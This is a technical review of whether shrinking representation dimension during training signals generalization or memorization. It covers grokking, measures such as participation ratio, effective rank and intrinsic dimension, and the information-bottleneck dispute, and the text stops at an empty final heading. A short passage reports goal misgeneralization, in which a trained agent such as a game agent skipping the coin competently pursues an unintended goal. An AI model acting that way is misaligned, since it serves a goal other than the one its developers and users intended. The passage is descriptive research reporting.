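# Representation compression during training as a signal of generalization or memorization

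## What it means for a network to memorize, generalize and compress

Representation compression is a decrease during training in the number of dimensions that a neural network's internal activity effectively occupies. Some researchers take this decrease as a sign that the network has found a general rule behind its training examples, and an increase or plateau as a sign that it is storing individual examples. If they are right, the measurement could be useful, since many versions of it need only the network's internal activity and no labels for new examples. But "compression marks generalization" can mean several things, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

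### Layers, representations and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input coded as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the result on. The last layer gives a score for every possible answer. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is the *representation* of that input at that layer.

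In a layer 128 units wide, the representation of each input is a point in 128-dimensional space, so a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. The cloud may lie close to a flat sheet, which has two dimensions, or along a curve, which locally has one. Compression means that the cloud comes to occupy fewer dimensions during training. There are several ways to count those dimensions and they can disagree, so a claim that a network "compressed" is hard to interpret without knowing the layer and the measure.

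Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the correct answers on the training data. The experimenter keeps other examples back as test data, which do not change the weights and are used only to check whether the network has learned a general solution (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*). A network generalizes when its accuracy carries over to examples it has never seen, and memorizes when it fits the training examples in a way that does not carry over.

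Most of the experiments in this field also use *weight decay*, a training rule that continually pulls the weights towards zero. In its usual form, training minimizes

loss on the training data + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. A weight then survives only if it earns its keep by lowering the loss. Pearce and colleagues give a clean demonstration, using a variant that penalizes the absolute size of the weights. They trained a small network on 1,200 random sequences of thirty 1s and 0s, and the task was to say whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were noise. While the network was memorizing, it had large weights on all thirty digits. By the time it answered the test sequences correctly, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk almost to nothing. With too little weight decay the network never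 stopped memorizing, and with too much it learned nothing at all.

### A lookup table and a rule

Arithmetic "modulo 5" keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses it to show how two very different solutions can have the same training loss. Suppose the training data consist of three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with three entries gets them all right, so its training loss is zero, but it gives no coherent answer for 2 + 4. The rule "add, then take the remainder" also has zero training loss, and it correctly gives 2 + 4 = 1.

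A lookup table for addition modulo 97 needs another entry for every training example, up to all 9,409 possible sums, while the rule for addition stays the same size however many examples there are. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) speculate that the table is therefore the smaller solution when there are few examples, and the rule is smaller when there are enough. They also worked out the rule that a trained network used to add numbers modulo 113. The network placed each number at an angle on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles. It did so at five different frequencies, each of which needs a sine and a cosine, so the final map from its 512 hidden units to the answer ran along only ten directions. Approximating the map with those ten directions left an error of less than 0.55% of the full map's size.

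*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy case, ordinary addition, to explain why a regular arrangement of this kind produces right answers on unseen sums. The network gives each number a position in space, adds the positions of the two numbers, and passes the total to a decoder that outputs the answer. Suppose training has taught the decoder to answer 14 for 6 + 8. If the numbers sit at regular intervals along a line, the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, so the decoder must also answer 14 for 5 + 9, even though that sum was not in its training data. If the positions are haphazard, the two totals land in different places and the training example doesn't help.

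### Grokking

The experiment that put memorization and generalization visibly apart came from OpenAI, and according to Quanta Magazine (2024) it began with an accident: the team let a small network train for much longer than usual. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported what happened. Retellings often describe the task as modular addition. Addition was one of a dozen operations in the study, but the headline run used division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. (Modulo 5, for instance, 3 divided by 2 is 4, because 4 × 2 = 8 leaves a remainder of 3.)

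The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it showed that 12 comes after 11. The network was a two-layer transformer, the same type of network as today's language models but much smaller, with about 400,000 weights outside its input and output tables. A random half of the 9,312 valid equations of this form served as training data and the rest as the test set, so the task was somewhat like filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

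The network fitted the training half of its data almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there became close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues used the term *grokking* for this pattern, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is near perfect. Studies define the grokking onset as the step at which test accuracy crosses a chosen threshold, which varies between studies. Power and colleagues turned off weight decay for this run to show how late generalization can start. In their other experiments, weight decay improved generalization the most, and it more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most alternatives.

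The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task of combining permutations, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, without grokking. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

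Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, later measured these dependences across 384 configurations of a simpler network. In the fitted formula, doubling the data makes the network generalize about four times sooner, while doubling its width makes it generalize only about 1.2 times sooner. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation, so it is a decent but imprecise guide. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks. Grokking is therefore better understood as a product of certain training settings than as a law of how networks learn. It is useful to researchers because it separates memorization from generalization in time, when the two normally overlap.

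### What the loss curve leaves out

The training curve was flat for most of the original run because a lookup table and a rule both bring the training loss close to zero. We therefore can't tell from that curve which of them the network has learned. The test loss was misleading because it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall. Anyone watching it at step 50,000 would have concluded that further training was doing harm.

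Test accuracy is also coarse, because an answer counts as right only when the correct option has the highest score. Zhao points out that the probability of the correct answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stayed at zero.

Meanwhile the weights keep changing. With the loss function that most of these experiments use, the loss never reaches exactly zero, as Nanda and colleagues note, so training can always lower it further. Weight decay also continues to act even when all the training answers are correct. *ILDR* (2026) describes representations that reorganize into a more compact form long after training appears to have converged by standard metrics. In the experiment with 1s and 0s, test loss dropped suddenly, but most of the weights had been moving smoothly from one solution to the other. A measure of dimension would have to detect this hidden movement.

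### The hypothesis and the claims inside it

The simplest form of the hypothesis is that a network needs fewer internal directions to represent a rule than a list of exceptions, so a drop in the dimension of its representations should indicate generalization. To give one input an arbitrary answer without changing the answers to its neighbours, the network has to move that input's representation away from theirs, and doing this for thousands of exceptions takes many directions. A rule treats many inputs alike, so the network can leave their representations on a simple shape such as a circle.

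Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) described an early version of this idea in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained image classifiers after replacing 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones. The local intrinsic dimension of the representations (roughly, the number of coordinates needed to describe them near a given point) first fell while test accuracy rose, then climbed as the networks fitted the wrong labels and test accuracy dropped. With clean labels, it only fell. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, framed the idea as a case of Occam's razor: if two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with simpler representations should generalize better. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) seeks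 a theory to explain why lower intrinsic dimension has repeatedly been associated with better generalization.

The step from "simple rule" to "few directions" is an intuition, though, not a theorem. Five thousand unrelated points can fit on a single curved line, and a complicated enough decoder could read a different answer off each of them. Some good rules also depend on many independent features of the input. Whether real networks fit this intuition is an empirical question, and people tend to conflate three claims about it.

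The most modest claim is that compression *accompanies* generalization. Brown and colleagues trained 16 small transformers on modular division and saw the intrinsic dimension of the last layer drop as test accuracy rose. The dimension's lowest value averaged 8.53 in the runs that grokked and 16.16 in those that did not. Even this claim has exceptions, including one in the same study. When the researchers increased weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) too much in image classifiers, the last-layer dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed near-perfect, but accuracy on new images got worse.

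A stronger claim is that compression comes before generalization. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) found this order in every setting tested. The participation ratio, a count of the directions that carry most of the variance, collapsed before the network generalized. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) found the reverse order in transformers. Rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset of grokking, which the paper dates to the first step with at least 95% test accuracy. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a lag of about 20,000 steps. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Kazanskii measured representations while the other two studies measured the rank of weight matrices. A claim about whether compression comes first therefore needs to name the measure.

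The strongest claim is that compression *causes* generalization. Kazanskii proposes this as a hypothesis, and Mehendale and Chopra reject it, calling compression a signature of grokking. Showing that compression comes first would not settle the question, because weight decay, for example, might simplify the representations early and separately bring about generalization later. Only experiments that force the representations' dimension up or down can test the causal claim.

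The uses of measuring compression depend on how compression relates to generalization. If the two merely occur together, the measurement can help describe a finished network. It can provide a warning during training only if compression comes first, by a useful margin. Compressing the representations can speed up generalization only if there is a causal link.

None of the three claims addresses whether compression indicates *which* rule the network has learned. Data are *in-distribution* when they come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different one. The test set in a grokking experiment is in-distribution, since it consists of the missing entries of the same table. If instead every training sum began with 1, the rules "add the two numbers" and "multiply them and add one" would agree on every training example and on every test example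 from the same source. They would differ on 2 and 4, where modulo 5 the first gives 1 and the second gives 4. Both rules are short, so a low dimension might show that a network had found a rule without showing which one.

The safety version of this problem is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including a game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect. The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond agents trained on rewards to any kind of learning, and adds the requirement that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal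 in the new situation.

An agent like this has a rule that works on everything that resembles its training, so it is not memorizing. Langosco and colleagues expect the goals that agents learn by mistake to be easier to learn than the intended ones, often because they depend on simpler features. If simpler rules need fewer directions, a network that has learned the wrong goal could show strong compression.

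## How the dimension of a representation is measured

Researchers determine whether a network's representations have compressed by computing a number from its activations. They use at least half a dozen different measures, and most of the calculations begin with the same few steps.

### From activations to a spectrum

Suppose we feed 1,000 inputs to a network and record the activations of one layer with 128 units. The result is a table with 1,000 rows and 128 columns. Kazanskii follows the usual procedure from here: subtract each column's mean, which centres the cloud of points on the origin, and compute the covariance matrix

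C = ZᵀZ / (n − 1),

where Z is the centred table and n is the number of inputs. C has 128 rows and 128 columns, and each entry measures how strongly two units vary together across the inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and the eigenvalue λ that belongs to each direction is the variance of the cloud along it. A cloud shaped like a pancake has two large eigenvalues and many small ones. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the *spectrum*.

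The simplest count of dimensions is the number of eigenvalues above zero, known as the rank. A little noise gives every direction some variance, so the rank of a 128-unit layer is nearly always 128. Ignoring directions below a cutoff helps with this problem. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a "numerical rank", which counts only the directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the largest one. But this counts a direction just above the cutoff the same as the dominant direction, and most researchers prefer a count that gives weak directions less weight.

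### From a spectrum to one number

The most common such count is the *participation ratio*:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly k. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that one extra tiny eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank by one. They also cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is 10, the ten directions with the most variance typically account for 70–80% of the total.

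The *effective rank* starts from each direction's share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …), and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

It also equals k for k equal eigenvalues. The table shows these measures for two small spectra with the same total variance. The last row shows a variant of effective rank that uses the square roots of the eigenvalues.

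| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | 4 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 64 / 22 = 2.91 | 64 / 49.38 = 1.30 |
| Effective rank | 3.36 | 1.66 |
| Effective rank from square roots | 3.83 | 2.98 |

The participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, because squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones more weight. The gap is wide when there is a long tail of weak directions. If one direction holds half the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 4.0 and the effective rank is 20. If training then reduces the hundred weak directions to ten that share the same variance equally, the effective rank drops to 6.3, while the participation ratio only drops to 3.6. The same network would therefore show strong compression by effective rank but almost none by participation ratio.

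The names of these measures also vary between papers. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for what this report calls the participation ratio. It helpfully describes this quantity as the ordinary rank with a penalty for uneven eigenvalues. For r non-zero eigenvalues with mean m and variance s², the participation ratio equals r / (1 + s²/m²).

The square-root variant in the table comes from *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which introduced it for image networks that learn without labels. It uses the entropy of the singular values of the activation table, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also calls its measure RankMe but computes it from the eigenvalues themselves. For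 the steeper spectrum in the table, the square-root version gives 2.98 and the eigenvalue version 1.66, so RankMe values from the two papers are not on the same scale. Garrido and colleagues warn against comparing values even between different training methods, since rank is only one of the things that affect performance. They wanted to spot networks whose representations had collapsed too far, so they treated a high value as a good sign.

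Another approach measures how fast the spectrum falls off. In many networks the i-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^(−α), which makes a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The fitted exponent α is called alpha-ReQ. A large α means a steep spectrum and few effective dimensions. With 100 eigenvalues that follow the rule exactly, the participation ratio is 16.5 for α = 1 and 2.5 for α = 2. Li and colleagues note that α doesn't depend on the width of the layer, which makes it attractive for comparing models of different sizes. The participation ratio at α = 1, by contrast, rises to 34 with 1,000 eigenvalues. According to *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026), the researchers who proposed alpha-ReQ argued that representations are best when α is near 1 and get worse as it moves away in either direction. Garrido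 and colleagues object that collapsed representations don't follow the assumed straight line. This limits the measure's use in studies of compression, where collapsed representations matter most.

### Counting coordinates on a curved surface

All the measures so far count straight directions. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral extends in three of them, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it. The *intrinsic dimension* is meant to capture this smaller number. Researchers usually estimate it with the method from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017).

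One method estimates dimension from the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. So if the points are spread evenly over the small region that contains both neighbours, the probability that μ exceeds a value x ≥ 1 is x^(−d). The median of μ is therefore 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The distribution of μ does not depend on the density of the points, which is a major advantage of the method.

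To get d from data, Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, let F(μ) be the fraction of points with a ratio up to μ, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate. The software package *intRinsic* (2021) also offers a maximum-likelihood version, which for n points is

d = (n − 1) / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μₙ).

The slope was 2.01 for 2,500 points from a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. For a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, the first estimate was only 6.05. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised it to 22.16, and this trimming became a standard part of the method.

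The estimated dimension also depends on the distance between neighbouring points. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a little noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart for the noise not to matter, and the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, the noise began to dominate the distances between them, and the estimate rose above the plane's true dimension. To correct for this, they repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and look for a plateau.

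A finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own, since some curve always passes through all of them. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), only the underlying surface from which the points came has a dimension. It is reasonable to assume such a surface exists for photographs or sentences, but much less reasonable for the 113 numbers in a modular-arithmetic task, because there are no others to sample.

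Different regions of a language model's activation space can have different dimensions, so *Less is More* (2025) computes the estimate separately in many small neighbourhoods. For one model, it sampled 7,000 text sequences, drew 60,000 token vectors from them (a token is a word or piece of a word), ran the two-neighbour method on the 128 nearest neighbours of each vector, and averaged the results. It removed duplicate vectors before computing the estimates, because the distance between identical points is zero, which makes the method's ratio undefined.

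### Numbers on a circle

Modular arithmetic shows how far apart these measures can be. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed placed numbers on circles at five frequencies. In an idealized version with five equally strong frequencies, the number n has ten coordinates, a pair

cos(2πkn/p), sin(2πkn/p)

for each frequency k. Over all p numbers, every coordinate has a variance of ½ and no two are correlated, so the spectrum consists of ten equal eigenvalues. The participation ratio is 5² / (10 × ¼) = 10, and the effective rank is also 10. Yet if n could slide continuously from 0 to p, the point would trace out a single closed curve, and one coordinate would be enough to locate it. Ten is the right answer for someone asking how many directions the next layer has to read. One is the right answer for someone asking how many quantities vary.

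The two-neighbour method gives neither. The distance between two numbers in this arrangement depends only on their difference, so if 45 is the nearest neighbour of 40, then 35 is exactly as near. Hence r₂ = r₁ and μ = 1 at every point, every ln μ is 0, and the formula divides by zero. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, prove a more general result about any finite set of points that is perfectly symmetric, meaning that a distance-preserving transformation of the set can carry any point to any other. In such a set μ need not be 1, but it is the same at every point, so the slope of the straight-line fit is undefined. They then added noise to the modular-addition points to break the ties. The method now returned a number, but it grew in inverse proportion to the noise over a thirtyfold range, with no plateau. When they added noise to a continuous doughnut-shaped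 surface in the same way, the method gave a stable value near 2.

The problem also occurs in trained networks. Kam and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden units on addition modulo 47 until it answered every test question correctly, and the method estimated the dimension of its learned number vectors at 68, more than the 64 dimensions available. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics* (2022) tests an estimator built for grid-like data, using square lattices in two and six dimensions. The estimator counts points inside two nested regions instead of comparing two distances, but it assumes that the points sit on a lattice, which a network's activations generally do not.

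The two-neighbour method can also miss real compression when a representation is symmetric. If a network used all 56 frequencies available modulo 113 with equal strength, every number would be equally far from every other, and the participation ratio would be 112. Using only five frequencies would reduce the participation ratio by a factor of about eleven, but the neighbour ratio would be exactly 1 in both cases. Some grokking studies apply the method to whole equations in a later layer rather than to the vectors for single numbers, so this result does not automatically invalidate them. However, an estimate from a nearly symmetric representation may largely reflect the size of the remaining irregularities.

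### Measures that use the labels

None of these measures takes into account which inputs belong to the same class. For a classifier, the shape of the representations matters mostly where it affects whether a flat boundary can separate one class from another. The GLUE framework (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency, unrelated to the language benchmark of the same name) takes this separability into account. It analyzes *class manifolds*, each of which is the cloud of representations of all inputs that share a label.

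The central quantity is the *critical dimension*, N_crit. When the class manifolds are projected onto random subspaces, N_crit is the smallest subspace dimension at which a flat boundary still separates them at least half the time. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) formally defines N_crit as an average over projections instead. The two definitions give nearly the same value when the fraction of subspaces that allow separation rises symmetrically from 0 to 1 as the dimension increases.

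They illustrate what N_crit adds with two elongated clouds side by side, one to the left of a vertical line and one to the right. Stretching both clouds along the line changes neither the best possible boundary, which is still the line, nor its accuracy. But the more the clouds are stretched, the more they overlap when viewed from a random angle, and N_crit rises. A low N_crit thus means that many different readouts of the representation would work, including poorly chosen ones.

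GLUE computes N_crit without trying thousands of projections. It repeatedly draws a random vector t, finds the nearest vector that classifies every point correctly, and records the squared distance between the two. N_crit is the average of these squared distances. In each draw, only a few points determine which correct vector is nearest to t, and a weighted mixture of those in a class is that class's *anchor point*. Over many draws, the anchor points concentrate on the parts of the manifold that matter for separating the classes, much as a support vector machine relies on the examples closest to its boundary.

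Three further measures come from the anchor points. The *task-relevant dimension*, D_eff, counts the dimensions in which they vary around their centre. The radius R_eff is the size of that variation relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1, and falls when a class shrinks without becoming easier to separate. For P classes they combine as

N_crit = P × D_eff / (Ψ_eff × (1 + R_eff⁻²)).

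Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues report a D_eff of 13.07 and a Ψ_eff of 0.956 for an older version of MobileNet, a small image classifier, and 10.06 and 0.924 for a newer version. They compare classes in pairs, so P = 2. They don't list the radius, but if it is 1 for both versions, N_crit is 26.14 / (0.956 × 2) = 13.7 for the older and 20.12 / (0.924 × 2) = 10.9 for the newer. If the older version's radius were 0.5 instead, its N_crit would be 5.5. Classes can therefore become much easier to separate without any change in their dimension, so a fall in N_crit alone is not evidence of fewer dimensions.

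The utility Ψ_eff matters most under neural collapse, where each class manifold shrinks towards a single point. As R_eff goes to zero, the term R_eff⁻² grows without limit, but Ψ_eff also goes to zero and offsets this growth, so N_crit stays above zero. *Two Speeds of Learning* tracks two alignments instead of reporting Ψ_eff. One is how similar the directions of the class centres are, and the other is how similar the directions of variation within the classes are.

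GLUE requires a label for every input, while participation ratio and intrinsic dimension do not. This is usually not a problem during training, since the training examples come with labels. In Kazanskii's notation, D_eff is the plain participation ratio.

### Choices that change the answer

Even with the measure fixed, a researcher has to make several decisions that can move the result by more than the effect under study.

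The result can depend on which layer is measured. Kazanskii found that the participation ratio of a network's deepest layer collapsed while the early layers hardly changed. Most of the other studies here measure the last layer before the output. For RankMe, Garrido and colleagues measure the rank at the output of a component that they discard after training, and use it to predict the quality of an earlier layer.

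**Inputs.** The representations of training and test inputs can differ in geometry, particularly when a network has memorized the training inputs. The topic of the text also matters. *Less is More* continued training a language model on a collection of dialogues, and the model's local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues from that collection. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia text it shifted by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so measuring only on Wikipedia would have shown almost no compression.

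The participation ratio can be computed over all inputs together, as Kazanskii does, or within each class and then averaged, as Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues do. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If ten classes have each collapsed to a point, and all ten points are equally far apart, the participation ratio over all inputs is 9, but there is no variation left to measure within a class.

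**Sample size.** The participation ratio comes out too low when there are few inputs. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for it:

1 / measured ≈ 1 / inputs + 1 / neurons + 1 / true.

The term for neurons matters mainly for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the cells. In an artificial network, one can record the whole layer and drop that term. If the layer's true participation ratio is 100, then 200 inputs give an estimate of about 67 and 2,000 inputs give about 95. If the true value falls to 50 during training, the estimate from 200 inputs falls from 67 to 40. A fixed sample preserves the direction of the change but understates its size. Comparing networks on samples of different sizes is worse. This can easily happen in grokking experiments, where researchers vary the amount of training data and may then measure the representations of all of it.

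Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the formula that multiply an input's activations by themselves. Their corrected estimator averages only over products of different inputs and, if necessary, different neurons. A small bias remains because the estimator divides one estimate by another.

GLUE also depends on sample size, because adding points to a class can only make the class harder to separate. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* uses 50 points per class and *Two Speeds of Learning* uses 30, so their N_crit values are not directly comparable.

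**Centring.** If the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 is moved 10 units from the origin along its longest direction and is not centred, the shift counts as variance. The first eigenvalue becomes 104, and the participation ratio falls from 2.91 to 1.08. A network that only added a constant to its activations would therefore appear to compress. The choice of mean also matters. Chun and colleagues subtract each neuron's mean across inputs, and note that subtracting each input's mean across neurons generally gives a different dimension.

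**Scaling.** Multiplying all activations by the same number changes none of the dimensions, but rescaling the units separately does. If the four directions with variances 7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are individual units, dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation makes the variances equal and raises the participation ratio from 1.30 to 4. Scaling every representation to the same length can also change the result.

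### Other quantities called dimension

Several papers on grokking report the "dimension" or "rank" of something other than representations, most commonly a weight matrix, as Mehendale and Chopra did. A weight matrix also has a spectrum, and the same formulas apply to it, but its rank can differ from that of the activations it produces. For example, a full-rank 128 × 128 weight matrix produces one-dimensional activations if all its inputs lie on a line. The time of measurement also matters, because the effective rank of the weights may still be changing at the step where a network groks.

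Kam and colleagues apply a participation ratio to weights to count how many frequencies a network uses for modular addition. Among networks trained on addition modulo 47, this count accounted for 90% of the variation in test loss. Across eight moduli it accounted for only 59%, so a measure that works well on one version of a task may work less well on others. Network width accounted for 92% across the same eight moduli.

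One can also measure the dimension of the path that the weights take during training, by saving them every hundred steps, treating each copy as a point, and computing the spectrum of those points. This dimension could be close to 1 even if the final network's representations fill a hundred dimensions. A related quantity is the number of independent directions in weight space that a model needs to learn a task. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) found that larger language models tend to need fewer, a result that *Less is More* distinguishes from its own measurements of activations.

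*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) derives an "effective dimensionality" from gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Of the measures discussed here, it is the most distantly related to the dimension of a representation. Wang links the weights in an artificial network. When a weight's gradient is among the largest 10%, part of it spills over to the gradients of neighbouring weights, which may push them over the threshold in turn. The size of the largest resulting avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights and D is the effective dimensionality. D rose from about 0.90 before the grokking transition to 1.20 after it, so doubling the number of weights multiplied the largest avalanche by about 1.9 before and 2.3 after.

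This D rises at the point where other studies report that dimension falls, but the findings don't conflict, because D measures how disturbances spread among gradients. Estimating it required networks of eight different sizes, so it can't be calculated from a single training run. The main experiment used a task with only four possible inputs, which served for both training and testing. Wang therefore calls the event an abrupt learning transition rather than delayed generalization, and relies on a companion study of modular addition for the link to ordinary grokking.

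## Why representations shrink or expand during training

The idea that networks compress what they have learned predates the work on grokking. Its best-known early version measured compression in bits of information instead of dimensions. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that networks spend most of their training discarding information about their inputs, and suggested that this is largely why they don't overfit. Other researchers soon showed that the effect depended on the type of network and the method of measurement. The dispute led to a more solid explanation, in which the representations of inputs from the same class move closer together.

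### The information bottleneck dispute

The *mutual information* between an input X and its representation T is

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input beforehand, in bits, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows T. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs. A representation that identifies each of them exactly carries 12 bits, and one that reveals only which half of the list an input belongs to carries 1 bit. According to the *information bottleneck* principle, a good representation keeps the information that helps to predict the label Y and drops the rest. It minimizes

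I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this on small networks whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each input was a pattern of twelve binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and the task was a yes-or-no question about the pattern. Each hidden unit used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate the mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell in. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the remaining 9,000 or so, the layers slowly lost information about the input.

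These networks had no weight decay or other explicit pressure towards simplicity, so the two researchers looked for the cause in the training steps. Each step uses a small random sample of the training data. Once the training error is small, each update depends mostly on how its sample differs from the others, so the weights drift almost at random. They argued that this drift blurs input details that the task doesn't need.

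Even in their own data, compression was sometimes harmful. When they trained networks on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase significantly reduced the layers' information about the correct label, and they attributed most of the overfitting to compression.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU networks also generalized well, but their information about the input never fell. A single unit that multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh is enough to explain the difference. While w is small, increasing it spreads the outputs over more bins, and the measured information rises. Once w is large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and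 lands in one of the two end bins, so the information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit where outputs can collect. Growing weights alone can therefore produce a compression phase in a tanh network.

The result also depends heavily on the bins. A tanh network without internal noise almost always gives different inputs different representations, even if the representations differ only in the tenth decimal place. The true mutual information for the 4,096 patterns is therefore 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached 12 bits.

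To test the role of random drift, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on the full training set at every step, which removes the randomness, and saw the same compression. They also found that compression and generalization could each occur without the other. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. Linear networks, which have no activation function, generalized well in one setting and badly in another, without compressing in either. The 2019 journal version of the paper attributes the original claims to "assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric".

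A narrower version of the idea survived, in which networks compress the irrelevant part of their input. When Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs relevant to the task and 70 of pure noise, its information about the noise rose at first and then fell, even though its information about the whole input showed no compression. This fall happened while the network was still fitting the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) also found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of smaller phases seemed to differ between layers.

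### From lost information to clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues made mutual information meaningful by adding a little noise to the output of every hidden unit. The noise makes two inputs hard to tell apart when their representations are close together, so the mutual information roughly reflects how many clusters remain distinguishable. Their simplest example is a single tanh unit with four inputs, where −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. As the weight grows, the four outputs first spread apart. Then the three same-class outputs gather near −1, and the mutual information dips each time one of them merges with the others.

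They saw the same thing in a noisy version of the original 12-digit network. Information in the fifth layer began to fall around epoch 80, when representations from the same class started to cluster. They then trained the network with a penalty that pushes the rows of each weight matrix to be equal in length and at right angles to one another, which keeps most units away from the extremes of tanh. Both the clusters and the compression disappeared. This network reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. In the compressing network, test loss started to rise around epoch 3,200 while two layers were still losing information. Compression was therefore unnecessary here, but a difference of one percentage point between two networks is weak evidence that it did harm.

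Clustering links the dispute about information to the dimension of representations, although the amount of information does not determine the number of dimensions. For example, 1,024 tight clusters along a straight line can carry 10 bits in one dimension.

### Neural collapse

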